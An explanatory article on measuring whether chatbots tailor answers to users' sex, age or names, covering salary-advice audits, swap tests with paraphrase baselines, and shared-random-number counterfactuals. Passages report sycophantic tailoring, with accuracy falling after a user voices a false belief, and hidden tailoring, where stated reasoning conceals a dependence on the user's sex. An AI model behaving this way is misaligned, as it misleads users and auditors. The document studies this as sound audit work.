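# Measuring whether a model's answer depended on the user's personal details

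## What it means for an answer to depend on the user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, which are programs that continue a text, set up to answer users. They now keep information about users between conversations and can guess more from a name or a way of writing. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers. This can be helpful, as when a vegetarian asks for recipes, but it can also harm users without their noticing, because each sees only one answer. Auditors look for these differences by changing details in the text a model receives, scoring how much each word affected the answer, and reading or altering the model's internal state.

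Suppose two users with identical qualifications ask a chatbot, in the same words, what starting salary to request for the same marketing manager job. The chatbot has a saved profile of each user, and the profiles differ only in sex and age. One describes a man of 35 and the other a woman of 45. The chatbot suggests $125,000 to the man and $118,000 to the woman.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 6,000 requests for negotiation advice that varied the candidate's sex, age (35 or 45) and occupation. Stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. In a second experiment with 80,000 requests, only first names and pronouns indicated the candidate's sex, and all four models still recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at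 $1,594.

### How a language model produces an answer

A prompt is the text a model receives. Besides the user's question, it usually includes instructions from the company that runs the chatbot and often some stored information about the user. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary an output probability, which is the probability that the token comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

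A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random that pick is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z_i*, the token's probability at temperature *T* is exp(*z_i*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the figure "125" has probability 0.6 at temperature 1 and "118" has 0.4. A user who asks twice may then see both figures, even though the profile hasn't changed. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and near zero the model picks "125" almost every time.

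Audits deal with this randomness in different ways. For yes/no questions, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added up the model's probabilities for "Yes", "yes" and "YES", did the same for "No", and dropped any question where the two sums together fell below 0.95. For salaries, they took one answer at temperature 0. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked for each salary 30 times at temperature 0.6. Probabilities reveal shifts too small to change the most likely answer, which a single answer at temperature 0 would miss. Sampled answers are closer to what users see.

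An auditor's measurements also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, as outsiders testing a commercial chatbot usually do. White-box access adds the activations and the model's weights, the fixed values that training produced. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone can have it for models with public weights, such as Llama.

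### How personal details reach the model

A cue is anything in the input that reveals or suggests a personal detail. The most direct cue is a stated trait. Sorokovikova and colleagues, for example, opened their salary question with a sentence giving the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. They point out that this sentence is unnecessary when a chatbot has a memory. Names are less direct. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's own models, describes how ChatGPT can store a name that a user mentions only in passing. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may also draw on the name attached to the account, past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user writes.

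Users have limited control over what goes into such a profile. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories that 80 people donated. They found no request from the user to save anything in 96% of cases, and 28% of the entries held personal data as European data-protection law defines it. Users also can't easily get a detail saved on purpose. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, repeated a set of political statements to ChatGPT ten times without producing a memory. A longer discussion of abortion did produce one, and ChatGPT then immediately saved a single sentence on another topic. OpenAI has since announced a background process that compiles a profile from many past conversations (*Dreaming*, June 2026).

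A user profile may just be extra text in the model's prompt. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in May 2025 that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's past conversations and inserted it into the prompt of every new chat. An auditor who controls the whole prompt can edit such a summary as easily as the question.

Earlier conversation and writing style are harder to isolate. Kearney and colleagues put real conversations from 1,396 people of known background before their test questions. The salary gaps they found were small, at most just over $400. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, the reverse of what Born and colleagues found, and older users got lower figures. The two studies used different models and also measured different things. Kearney and colleagues compared conversations by different people, so topics varied along with identity, and some users may have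 stated their identity outright. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six kinds of cue on seven models and found that the choice of cue can change which groups a model appears to treat differently. An audit that varies only names therefore doesn't show how a saved profile would affect the answers.

Some details can affect an answer without appearing as text in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general topics, times of use and the age of the account. If it estimates that they are, it applies extra protections to the whole account.

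### Dependence as a counterfactual

An answer depends on a personal detail if changing only that detail would have changed the answer or its probability. Tailoring is dependence on the user's own personal details, whether welcome or not. Eloundou and colleagues similarly distinguish first-person fairness, toward the user, from third-person fairness, toward people whom a model assesses, such as loan applicants.

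In the salary example, the counterfactual is the figure the chatbot would have suggested to the woman if her profile had listed a man of the same age. The figure it gave the man can't be used as the counterfactual because he is also ten years younger. Separating the effect of sex from that of age takes two more profiles, a woman of 35 and a man of 45. Born and colleagues used this design, which pairs each sex with each age, in their first experiment.

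Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, put the idea in formal terms. Their opening example is the question of what color a football is. The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown, while a British user probably means the black and white ball. In their causal graph, the model takes from the text both a meaning *S* and, possibly, a background *B* of the user, and both can shape the response *Y*. With the user's actual circumstances at the front, the chain runs:

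detail → cue → the model's inference about the user → answer

The background has a causal effect on the response if there are two values *b₀* and *b₁* for which

P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b₀*)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b₁*)).

The operator "do" means that an experimenter sets the user's background and changes nothing else. Comparing the answers that women and men happen to receive is different, because the two groups may ask about different jobs.

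In 2024 Jin and colleagues thought that researchers could not yet locate *B* inside a model and set it directly, so they proposed an indirect intervention. The experimenter takes a question written in the style of one background, rewrites it in the style of another while preserving the meaning, and collects both responses. After repeating this for many questions, the experimenter uses a statistical test to check whether the paired responses differ more than chance would explain. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the background the experimenter writes into the text may not be the one the model infers. If a model does not associate the chosen name with women, the salary gap will look smaller than it is. An imperfect rewrite can make the gap look larger than it is by changing the question's meaning along with its style.

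A name might also shift the salary figure through word associations picked up in training, without the model inferring the user's sex. The graph leaves out this route, but the counterfactual definition covers it because it compares answers regardless of how the cue affected them.

### Present, represented, used, disclosed

Four questions about the salary example are easy to run together:

- Is the user's sex present in the input, openly or through a cue?
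- Does the model represent it, in the sense that its activations carry the information?
- Does the recommended figure depend on it?
- Does the answer, or the reasoning that many models write out first, disclose that it does?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The woman's age may be in her profile and show up in the activations while the figure stays the same at any age. Jin and colleagues note that a model might identify a user's background without using it, and warn that someone could still induce it to use the information. A detail can also affect the answer when nobody stated it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT four opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers for the Republican-leaning profile mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and answers for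 the Democratic-leaning profile mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. This was a qualitative reading of a small set of answers, so it is better evidence that such inference happens than of how large the effect is.

A chatbot's wording can hide a dependence on the user's personal details or suggest one that does not exist. If the chatbot justifies $118,000 by the local job market alone but would have given a man a higher figure, that is hidden tailoring, because neither the answer nor the stated reasoning reveals the dependence. An answer can also open with "given your stage of life" and then recommend the same sum the chatbot would have recommended to anyone. ChatGPT can list the memories and chats that contributed to an answer under the heading "Sources", but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

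### The average and the single answer

Most audits report an average effect, which is the expected answer under one value of the detail minus the expected answer under the other. But if a model told women to ask for $5,000 more than men in nursing and $5,000 less in engineering, the average effect over both fields would be zero even though every answer depended on gender. Kearney and colleagues therefore report both "sensitivity", the share of questions on which answers differ significantly between groups, and "bias", a consistent lean across all the questions. In some of their subject areas, answers to women and men, or to Black and White users, differed on more than half of the questions.

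An average gap also doesn't show that one particular woman got a lower figure because of her sex. Chatbot answers vary randomly, and Eloundou and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from one or two of them. For a single answer, it makes sense to ask how much the detail changed its probability. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) measures how much a description of the user changes the log probability of each token in a fixed answer. If the woman's profile raised the probability of "118" from 0.2 to 0.4, the score for that token would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Under standard assumptions of causal inference, the score equals the causal effect of the description on that token, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the description.

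### Welcome tailoring and sycophantic tailoring

Users often want tailored answers. OpenAI's examples include vegetarian meals for a vegetarian and camera equipment that fits what the user already owns. Age can also be a legitimate reason to tailor an answer. Advice on pension saving should differ for a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old, and ChatGPT reduces graphic violence for users estimated to be under 18.

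Sycophantic tailoring moves an answer away from what is accurate and toward what the user believes or wants to hear. Jin and colleagues tested for it with prompts in which the user stated a true or false belief, such as that the Earth is round or flat, and then asked a factual question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower after a false belief.

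That verdict was possible because the questions had known answers, which salary advice lacks. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024), an earlier audit, found that GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations differed by $22,907 on average between prompts in an employee's voice and prompts in an employer's. The difference could be sound advice, since an opening request is not the same as an opening offer, or it could come from a tendency to please whoever asks, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

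An experiment can show whether an answer depends on the user's sex, but whether it should is a separate question. The gap between women and men in Born and colleagues' experiments is not clearly welcome. It is not sycophantic in the usual sense either, because the users had expressed no preference for the models to flatter. One defense of the models is that they predict what women and men on average want from a job. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own wishes is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate.

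### Exposing tailoring and certifying its absence

An audit may try to show that a model tailors its answers to the user, or that it doesn't. A single prompt shows tailoring, at least for that prompt, if the distribution of answers differs between two user profiles by more than either chance or harmless rewording would produce. No finite set of prompts can prove that a model never tailors its answers, because users can phrase a question in endless ways and the model's answers may depend on the profile under the next wording.

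Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for project ideas using the ambiguous abbreviation "ECE". ChatGPT suggested either education or engineering projects, and the mix varied with the user's name. When they changed "5" in the request to "some", the difference between names disappeared, so an auditor who tested only the second wording would have missed it.

Jin and colleagues point out that a significant difference in a sample is enough to show tailoring, but a test that finds no significant difference does not show that no difference exists, because that would require checking every case, which is impossible. Their own results show that a null finding can mislead. They tested whether models write worse essays for users of non-standard English and concluded that GPT-4 showed no disparity. Yet their figures for GPT-4 include a difference between standard and African American English with a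 p-value below 0.005, which is below the threshold of 0.017 that they had set.

An auditor can offer a certificate instead of proof. A certificate is a claim, with a stated error rate and scope, that an answer's dependence on given details is below a stated size. In the salary example, the claim might be that changing the sex in the profile moves the recommended figure by less than $500 on average, over a defined set of jobs and wordings. It would hold only for the model tested. Born and colleagues restrict their findings to particular model versions because companies update commercial models frequently.

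## Swap tests: change one detail and compare the answers

A swap test, also called counterfactual prompting, changes one personal detail in the input, keeps the rest and compares the answers. It needs only black-box access, and most of the audits described so far are swap tests of some kind. The method has a weakness that many audits overlook. Changing a detail also changes the wording, and language models react to wording changes that have nothing to do with the user.

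### From cue to result

An auditor first chooses a cue, which in the salary example might be a first name or the profile line that gives the user's sex. The choice determines how much text has to change. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a study of swap tests as a method, gives the example of a medical question from someone who writes "28F". Swapping the sex changes one token out of 58, while rewriting the same question in a more expressive style takes 222 token edits.

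The auditor then builds matched pairs of prompts that are identical apart from the cue. It makes sense to leave out questions where the detail justifies a different answer. Yang and colleagues took diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and dropped those in which the patient's sex was clinically relevant, which left 919. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put each of eight self-descriptions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", in front of each of 30 career questions. The descriptions covered every combination of two ages, two sexes, and US-born or immigrant.

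Some audits compare a prompt that contains the detail with one that lacks it. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds one phrase about a patient's circumstances to a case description and compares the model's urgency rating with and without the phrase. The two prompts differ in length as well as content.

Next, the auditor collects answers and, where possible, output probabilities. In their tests on medical advice, Yang and colleagues drew three answers per prompt at temperature 0.7, kept the majority answer, and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Finally, the auditor measures the difference within each pair and tests whether the average over all pairs is larger than chance would produce. Comparing answers within pairs removes differences between questions, which can be much larger than any effect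 of the user's sex.

### Three ways to measure the difference

The simplest measure is the flip rate. If *a_i* is the model's answer to question *i* and *a_i′* its answer after the swap, then over *N* questions

flip rate = (number of questions with *a_i* ≠ *a_i′*) / *N*.

Anyone can calculate the flip rate from the answers alone. But if a swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes" and the flip rate stays at zero. The flip rate also counts a change from "yes" to "no" the same as the reverse.

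The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. Let *P*(*k*) be the probability of answer *k* before the swap, *Q*(*k*) its probability afterwards, and *M*(*k*) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*k*) log₂[*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)],

where the sums run over all possible answers. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02. So does a rise from 0.85 to 0.95, because the divergence has no sign. An auditor who finds that the answers to women and men diverge by 0.02 on average still doesn't know which group hears "yes" more often.

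A signed regression coefficient supplies the direction. Let *y* be the log-odds of "yes", ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and let Δ*_i* be the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds for a comparison prompt. Code *d_i* as +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The model is

Δ*_i* = β*d_i* + ε*_i*,

where ε*_i* is whatever else moved the answer to question *i*. The estimate of β is the average of *d_i*Δ*_i*, so a negative value means that "yes" becomes less likely when the person is a woman. Like any average effect, it can be zero when opposite effects on different questions cancel out.

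The choice of measure also affects how easily an audit can detect an effect. Yang and colleagues simulated yes/no answers with effects of known size. At moderate effect sizes, tests on the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) detected the effect reliably, while tests on the flip rate were positive in roughly 5% of runs, about as often as they would be with no effect. The flip-rate tests did worst when a model gave nearly everyone the same answer. But the JSD requires output probabilities, which some commercial providers don't release. An outsider testing such a chatbot has to use flip rates or estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

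### Every edit also changes the wording

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time, and 94.8% of the time when they wrote "R.A. Fisher" with dots. They drew 168,700 answers to each version, so chance can't explain the gap. The caption to their results also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not account for all of it. Still, a trivial edit that changed nothing about the user produced a gap of almost 8 percentage points, which would look like strong evidence of tailoring if a swap test found it between women and men.

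Yang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of causal inference. An experimenter can't set the user's sex directly and has to convey it through a pronoun, a stated trait or a name. Each option changes the vocabulary and sentence structure differently, which can also affect the answer. The effect of sex on the answer would be a single number only if every way of conveying sex gave the same result, a condition statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. Language models don't meet this condition, as Weeber and colleagues' comparison of six kinds of cue also suggests.

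Yang and colleagues' remedy is a paraphrase baseline, which is the amount by which answers change when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. For every original prompt, the auditor prepares a version with the detail swapped and a second version that keeps the detail and rewords something else. The quantity of interest is

*D_i* = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased).

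If changing the detail affects the answer more than ordinary rewording does, *D_i* should be positive on average, which a paired t-test can check. For flip rates, Yang and colleagues resample the questions 1,000 times and count how often the swap flips no more answers than the paraphrase does.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage their problem at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. A one-word swap would therefore seem to have little effect compared with a paraphrase that rewrote the whole question. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 try up to 50 times to write a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the swap's.

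On the 919 MedQA questions, swapping the patient's sex changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers. That figure doesn't by itself show that the answers depended on sex, because paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of them, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often but did show a detectable effect of sex. The swap changed 7.4% of its answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.038), and the difference in JSD was also significant (p = 0.016).

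Acharyya and colleagues use rewordings in a more demanding way. They estimate the rate of "yes" for each of several harmless rewordings, *p₁* to *p_m*, and for the prompt under test, *p′*. They report a difference only if the distance to the nearest reworded prompt,

*T* = min*_j* |*p_j* − *p′*|,

exceeds a set tolerance. A swap then has to push the rate of "yes" away from everything that rewording can produce, whereas in Yang and colleagues' test it only has to cause more change than a paraphrase on average. The cost is that a real effect becomes harder to detect as the auditor adds rewordings, because one of them is more likely to land near *p′* by chance.

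### Earlier findings tested against the baseline

Yang and colleagues used their baseline to recheck several published audits. The audits concern people described in a prompt, such as patients and applicants, but the method is the same when that person is the user.

MedPerturb is a set of 100 patient descriptions with three yes/no questions about each: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs tests or a referral. Its creators had reported that changes of gender and style affect language models more than they affect human experts. Yang and colleagues tested four edits (swapping gender markers, removing them, adding uncertain language and adding colorful language) on three questions, two Llama models and five measures, for a total of 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model and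 none for gender.

Even those five need some caution, because the colorful rewrites were often too extensive for the paraphrases to match. Where an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance. The others all changed too little, which makes the edit's effect look larger by comparison. The gender results don't have this problem, since 98% of their paraphrases were within the tolerance.

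Controlling for random sampling isn't enough to show that an answer depended on a personal detail. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited one, then shuffled the twenty answers to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 differed by more than chance. But 12 of those 14, including the gender swap on two questions for the larger model, showed no significant effect against the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so the wording may not explain all 12 cases. The same limit applies to the clinical triage audit that added phrases to case descriptions. It made the model's output deterministic so that any shift would come from the added text, but determinism alone can't separate the effect of what a phrase says about the patient from the effect of adding words.

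DiscrimEval tests a model's yes/no decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues compared 14 profiles with a 60-year-old white man across 70 scenarios. The raw differences were large. In Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. But none of the 14 profiles changed the answers of either model they tested significantly more than a paraphrase of the same size did.

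Bias in Bios, a dataset of real professional biographies, gave the opposite result. The models had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models tested, Qwen3 8B and 32B, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. But in the 32B model, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The difference was this small because the models were usually very confident, with log-odds that varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to the next. A shift of 0.5 lowers a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%, but it barely changes a probability of 99.99%.

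Yang and colleagues also ran two controls. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of answers in the smaller Llama model and 96% in the larger one, far above the baseline. As a negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. This had no significant effect on four of the five measures in the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). The controls show that the method detects a very large effect and doesn't regularly report an effect where there is none. They are less informative about whether it detects a moderate effect in a sample of 100, for which the simulations are a better guide.

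### What a null result leaves open

The paraphrase baseline is conservative because rewording a medical case may change its meaning. Even small changes can shift the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. The answer should then change too, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect of the swap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading their null results as a failure to distinguish the swap from rewording, not as evidence of no effect. Samples of 70 or 100 prompts and strict corrections for multiple tests also make null results more likely.

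It also matters whether the test takes the sign of each change into account. Suppose that rewording a salary question moves the recommended figure up or down by $3,000 at random, and that changing the user from a man to a woman adds a $1,000 reduction to that random movement. The swap then moves the figure either down by $4,000 or up by $2,000. The average size of the change is $3,000, the same as for a paraphrase, so a test that ignores sign would find nothing, even though the figures recommended to women would be $1,000 lower on average. Over 400 questions, the average gap between answers to the swapped and paraphrased prompts would have a standard error of about $210, so a signed test would easily detect the effect.

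The difference between random and consistent changes matters to users because random effects of wording fall on everyone and largely cancel out over many conversations, while a consistent push adds up against the same group. It also weakens the result for DiscrimEval, where Yang and colleagues used only unsigned measures. They explain that the signed regression doesn't apply as directly there, since every profile is compared with a single reference. But an auditor could still run a simpler signed test by checking whether the average shift for a Black applicant differs from the average shift for a paraphrase. An average shift of 1.00 in the log-odds is twice the effect they found on Bias in Bios, though on another task and with far fewer prompts. Their finding of 0 out of 14 shows that the profiles didn't cause larger changes than rewording, but not whether they caused changes in a consistent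 direction.

A test that measures the direction of a change also needs a paraphrase baseline, because paraphrasing can shift answers in one direction too. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, the probability of denying treatment differed significantly in 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups. Paraphrasing alone shifted that probability significantly in 18 of 28 comparisons under the same statistical correction. An auditor should therefore subtract the average shift caused by paraphrasing from the shift measured after the swap, as Yang and colleagues do in their regression on the Bias in Bios dataset.

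In the salary example, the woman's figure could have fallen because of the concept "woman" or because of the word. Both count as dependence, so as far as her own answer goes, she has no reason to care which it was. But if adding a comma would have changed the figure just as much, her case is no evidence that the model gives special weight to sex. An audit that claims a model treats women differently needs to compare the change with the baseline, preferably using a signed test.

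### Would this user have received a different answer?

Users who suspect unequal treatment usually want to know about the one answer they received. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to request a raise this year, and it answers "yes" with probability 0.60. With a woman's profile, the probability is 0.55. If an auditor samples one answer for each profile, the two will disagree with probability

0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.49.

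Almost all of this disagreement is due to chance. Two answers sampled with the man's profile would disagree 48% of the time.

Researchers have proposed removing the chance element by using the same random numbers for both answers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, developed the idea independently. Both rely on a known way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token *t* in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number *G_t* from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

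chosen token = the *t* with the largest log *p_t* + *G_t*.

Each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns it. All the randomness comes from the numbers *G_t*, so an auditor can keep them fixed, change the profile and run the model again.

In the example, the model answers "yes" whenever *G*(no) − *G*(yes) is below the log-odds of "yes", which are 0.405 for the man's profile and 0.201 for the woman's. With shared random numbers, the two answers differ only if this difference falls between 0.201 and 0.405, which happens 5% of the time. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for two models that answer the same question, and the same calculation applies to one model with two prompts. If the answers are "yes" with probabilities *p* and *q*, the rate of disagreement is *p*(1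 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) with separate random numbers and |*p* − *q*| with shared ones.

If the man received a "yes", the chance that a woman's profile would have produced a "no" is 0.05/0.60, or about 8%. If he received a "no", the woman's profile would certainly also have produced a "no".

Shared random numbers also let an audit use fewer samples. They remove much of the noise from the comparison without changing each profile's probabilities or the average difference between profiles. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared pairs of models, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The reduction was largest when the two models were similar, so it should also be large for a single model whose prompts differ in one detail. For yes/no questions, an auditor who can read the probabilities doesn't need to sample at all.

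Chatzi and colleagues used the method to test the effect of changing a person's sex. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people, then switched each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random numbers. The invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have shown no difference. But when a man was changed to a woman, the income usually stayed the same or fell, and when a woman was changed to a man, it usually stayed the same or rose.

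Even with shared random numbers, a small change in wording can change the answer. In another test, Chatzi and colleagues changed a heroine's name from Lyra to Maeve and regenerated her story. The opening stayed the same, but Lyra ended up alone, while Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship also changed the story. One different token early in a text changes the context for every later token, so small differences grow. Yang and colleagues note that the two methods complement each other, because shared random numbers control for the randomness of the output and paraphrases control for the wording of the input.

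The method requires some access to how the model generates text. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token while the model writes. Ravfogel and colleagues can start from an existing answer even if nobody saved its random numbers. They draw random numbers that would have made the model produce that answer, then reuse them with the altered model or prompt. Since many sets of numbers fit the same answer, repeating this gives a range of alternative answers with different probabilities.

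### An assumption that data cannot check

The 5% figure depends on how the random numbers connect the two answers, and no experiment on the answers can show which connection is right. An auditor who asks about the man's profile and the woman's profile a million times each will learn only the two probabilities, 0.60 and 0.55. Many connections are consistent with those probabilities, and the table shows three. In the last one, a random draw that favors "yes" for one profile favors "no" for the other.

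| | Separate random numbers | Shared random numbers | Opposed random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 33% | 55% | 15% |
| Man "yes", woman "no" | 27% | 5% | 45% |
| Man "no", woman "yes" | 22% | 0% | 40% |
| Both "no" | 18% | 40% | 0% |
| Total disagreement | 49% | 5% | 85% |

In every column, the man gets a "yes" 60% of the time and the woman 55%. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two mechanisms can produce the same results in every possible experiment and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case.

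Researchers usually justify the Gumbel method by its counterfactual stability, which means that an answer changes only if the edit made some other answer relatively more likely. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that picked token A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4. If an edit raises A to 0.7, it would be odd to conclude that the model would have picked B. Ravfogel and colleagues also argue mathematically that if sampling works by adding independent random numbers from one distribution to the tokens' scores, and there are more than two tokens, only Gumbel numbers reproduce the model's probabilities. But sampling doesn't have to work that way, and other methods are also stable. Chatzi and colleagues also cite research arguing that stability needs a justification specific to each application.

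The assumption affects which conclusion an audit is likely to reach. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel method always raises the probability of the token that the model already produced. In the example, once the man has received a "yes", the probability of a "yes" with the woman's profile rises from 0.55 to 0.92. With only two possible answers, 5% is the lowest rate of disagreement that any connection allows. A company that reported only this figure would make its chatbot look as good as possible, so an auditor would do better to report the two probabilities as well.

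Unlike an outsider, a developer can look up how its own software samples. According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, uses the Gumbel method. If the developer saved the random numbers, it could rerun a conversation with a different profile and see what its system would have produced. Even so, switching to another sampler could change the conclusion about individual users without changing the probability of any answer.

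### When the answer is a paragraph

Most chatbot answers are longer than "yes" or a salary figure. Next-token probabilities are of little use for comparing these longer answers, because two answers can open with different words and still give the same advice. An auditor needs another way to measure the difference between two texts, and each method introduces its own errors.

Counting words is the most transparent option. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues measured how cautious career advice sounded by counting words and phrases such as "might" and "it depends" per 100 words. They limited the answers to about 120 to 150 words so that length wouldn't distort the comparison, and collected one answer for each combination of question and identity. In an answer this short, a single extra "might" raises the score by 0.7 to 0.8. A "could" that expresses doubt about the user's abilities also counts the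 same as one that offers a choice. The scores are therefore noisy, although averaging over 30 questions helps.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare meanings instead. They sample several answers to each of two prompts and use another model to convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate how similar the answers to the original prompt are to one another, and how similar they are to the answers to the edited prompt. If the edit has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. To test this, the software shuffles all the answers between the two prompts *B* times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

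(1 + count) / (1 + *B*).

The test works for any text and needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it detects only differences that the embedding captures. Rauba and colleagues say that a negative result means no detectable change of meaning under the chosen similarity measure, and that the answers may still differ in other ways. This could be a serious limitation for salary advice, since two paragraphs that differ only in recommending $118,000 or $125,000 may have almost the same embedding. The test also compares the edit's effect only with the variation from random sampling, so a harmless rewording can produce a positive result. An auditor can run the test on paraphrases to see how often that happens.

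The most flexible option is a judge model, a language model that rates the answers or picks the better one. It can assess qualities that a word list would miss, such as encouragement or usefulness, but it may have the same bias that the audit is meant to detect. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested for this bias in a reward model, a model trained to score how good a response is, by scoring each response twice and changing only the race or gender stated in the prompt. The reward model scored the same response about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white or male person. It also scored responses higher when they were paired with the prompt that had produced them, by 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender.

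An auditor who used this reward model to compare the quality of answers to men and women would have found a gap even if every answer had been the same. The auditor can measure how much the judge itself adds to the gap by scoring identical answers under both prompts, as the researchers did here, and then subtract that amount. Hiding the user's details from the judge is simpler, but the judge then can't assess whether advice suits the user, and an answer that begins "as a woman in engineering" reveals the detail anyway.

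Using shared rather than separate random numbers can also change the results when a judge compares answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers from six models. Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place when the models used separate random numbers, but the original ranked first alone when they used shared ones. The results differed because a judge's choice records only which answer won, so lucky draws don't average out as they do for scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also warn that GPT-4o's preferences may not match people's.

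## What swap tests have found about users' identity

Researchers who vary a user's identity have reached very different conclusions. OpenAI found that users' names led ChatGPT to produce a harmful stereotype in about one case in a thousand, while Born and colleagues found that names changed salary advice by as much as $15,915. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies conveyed identity to the models in different ways, including stored names, explicit statements and earlier conversations.

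### Names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and the name was the most common single entry in its memory. The researchers took the first message from real chats and had the model answer it again with different stored names, which were typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter.

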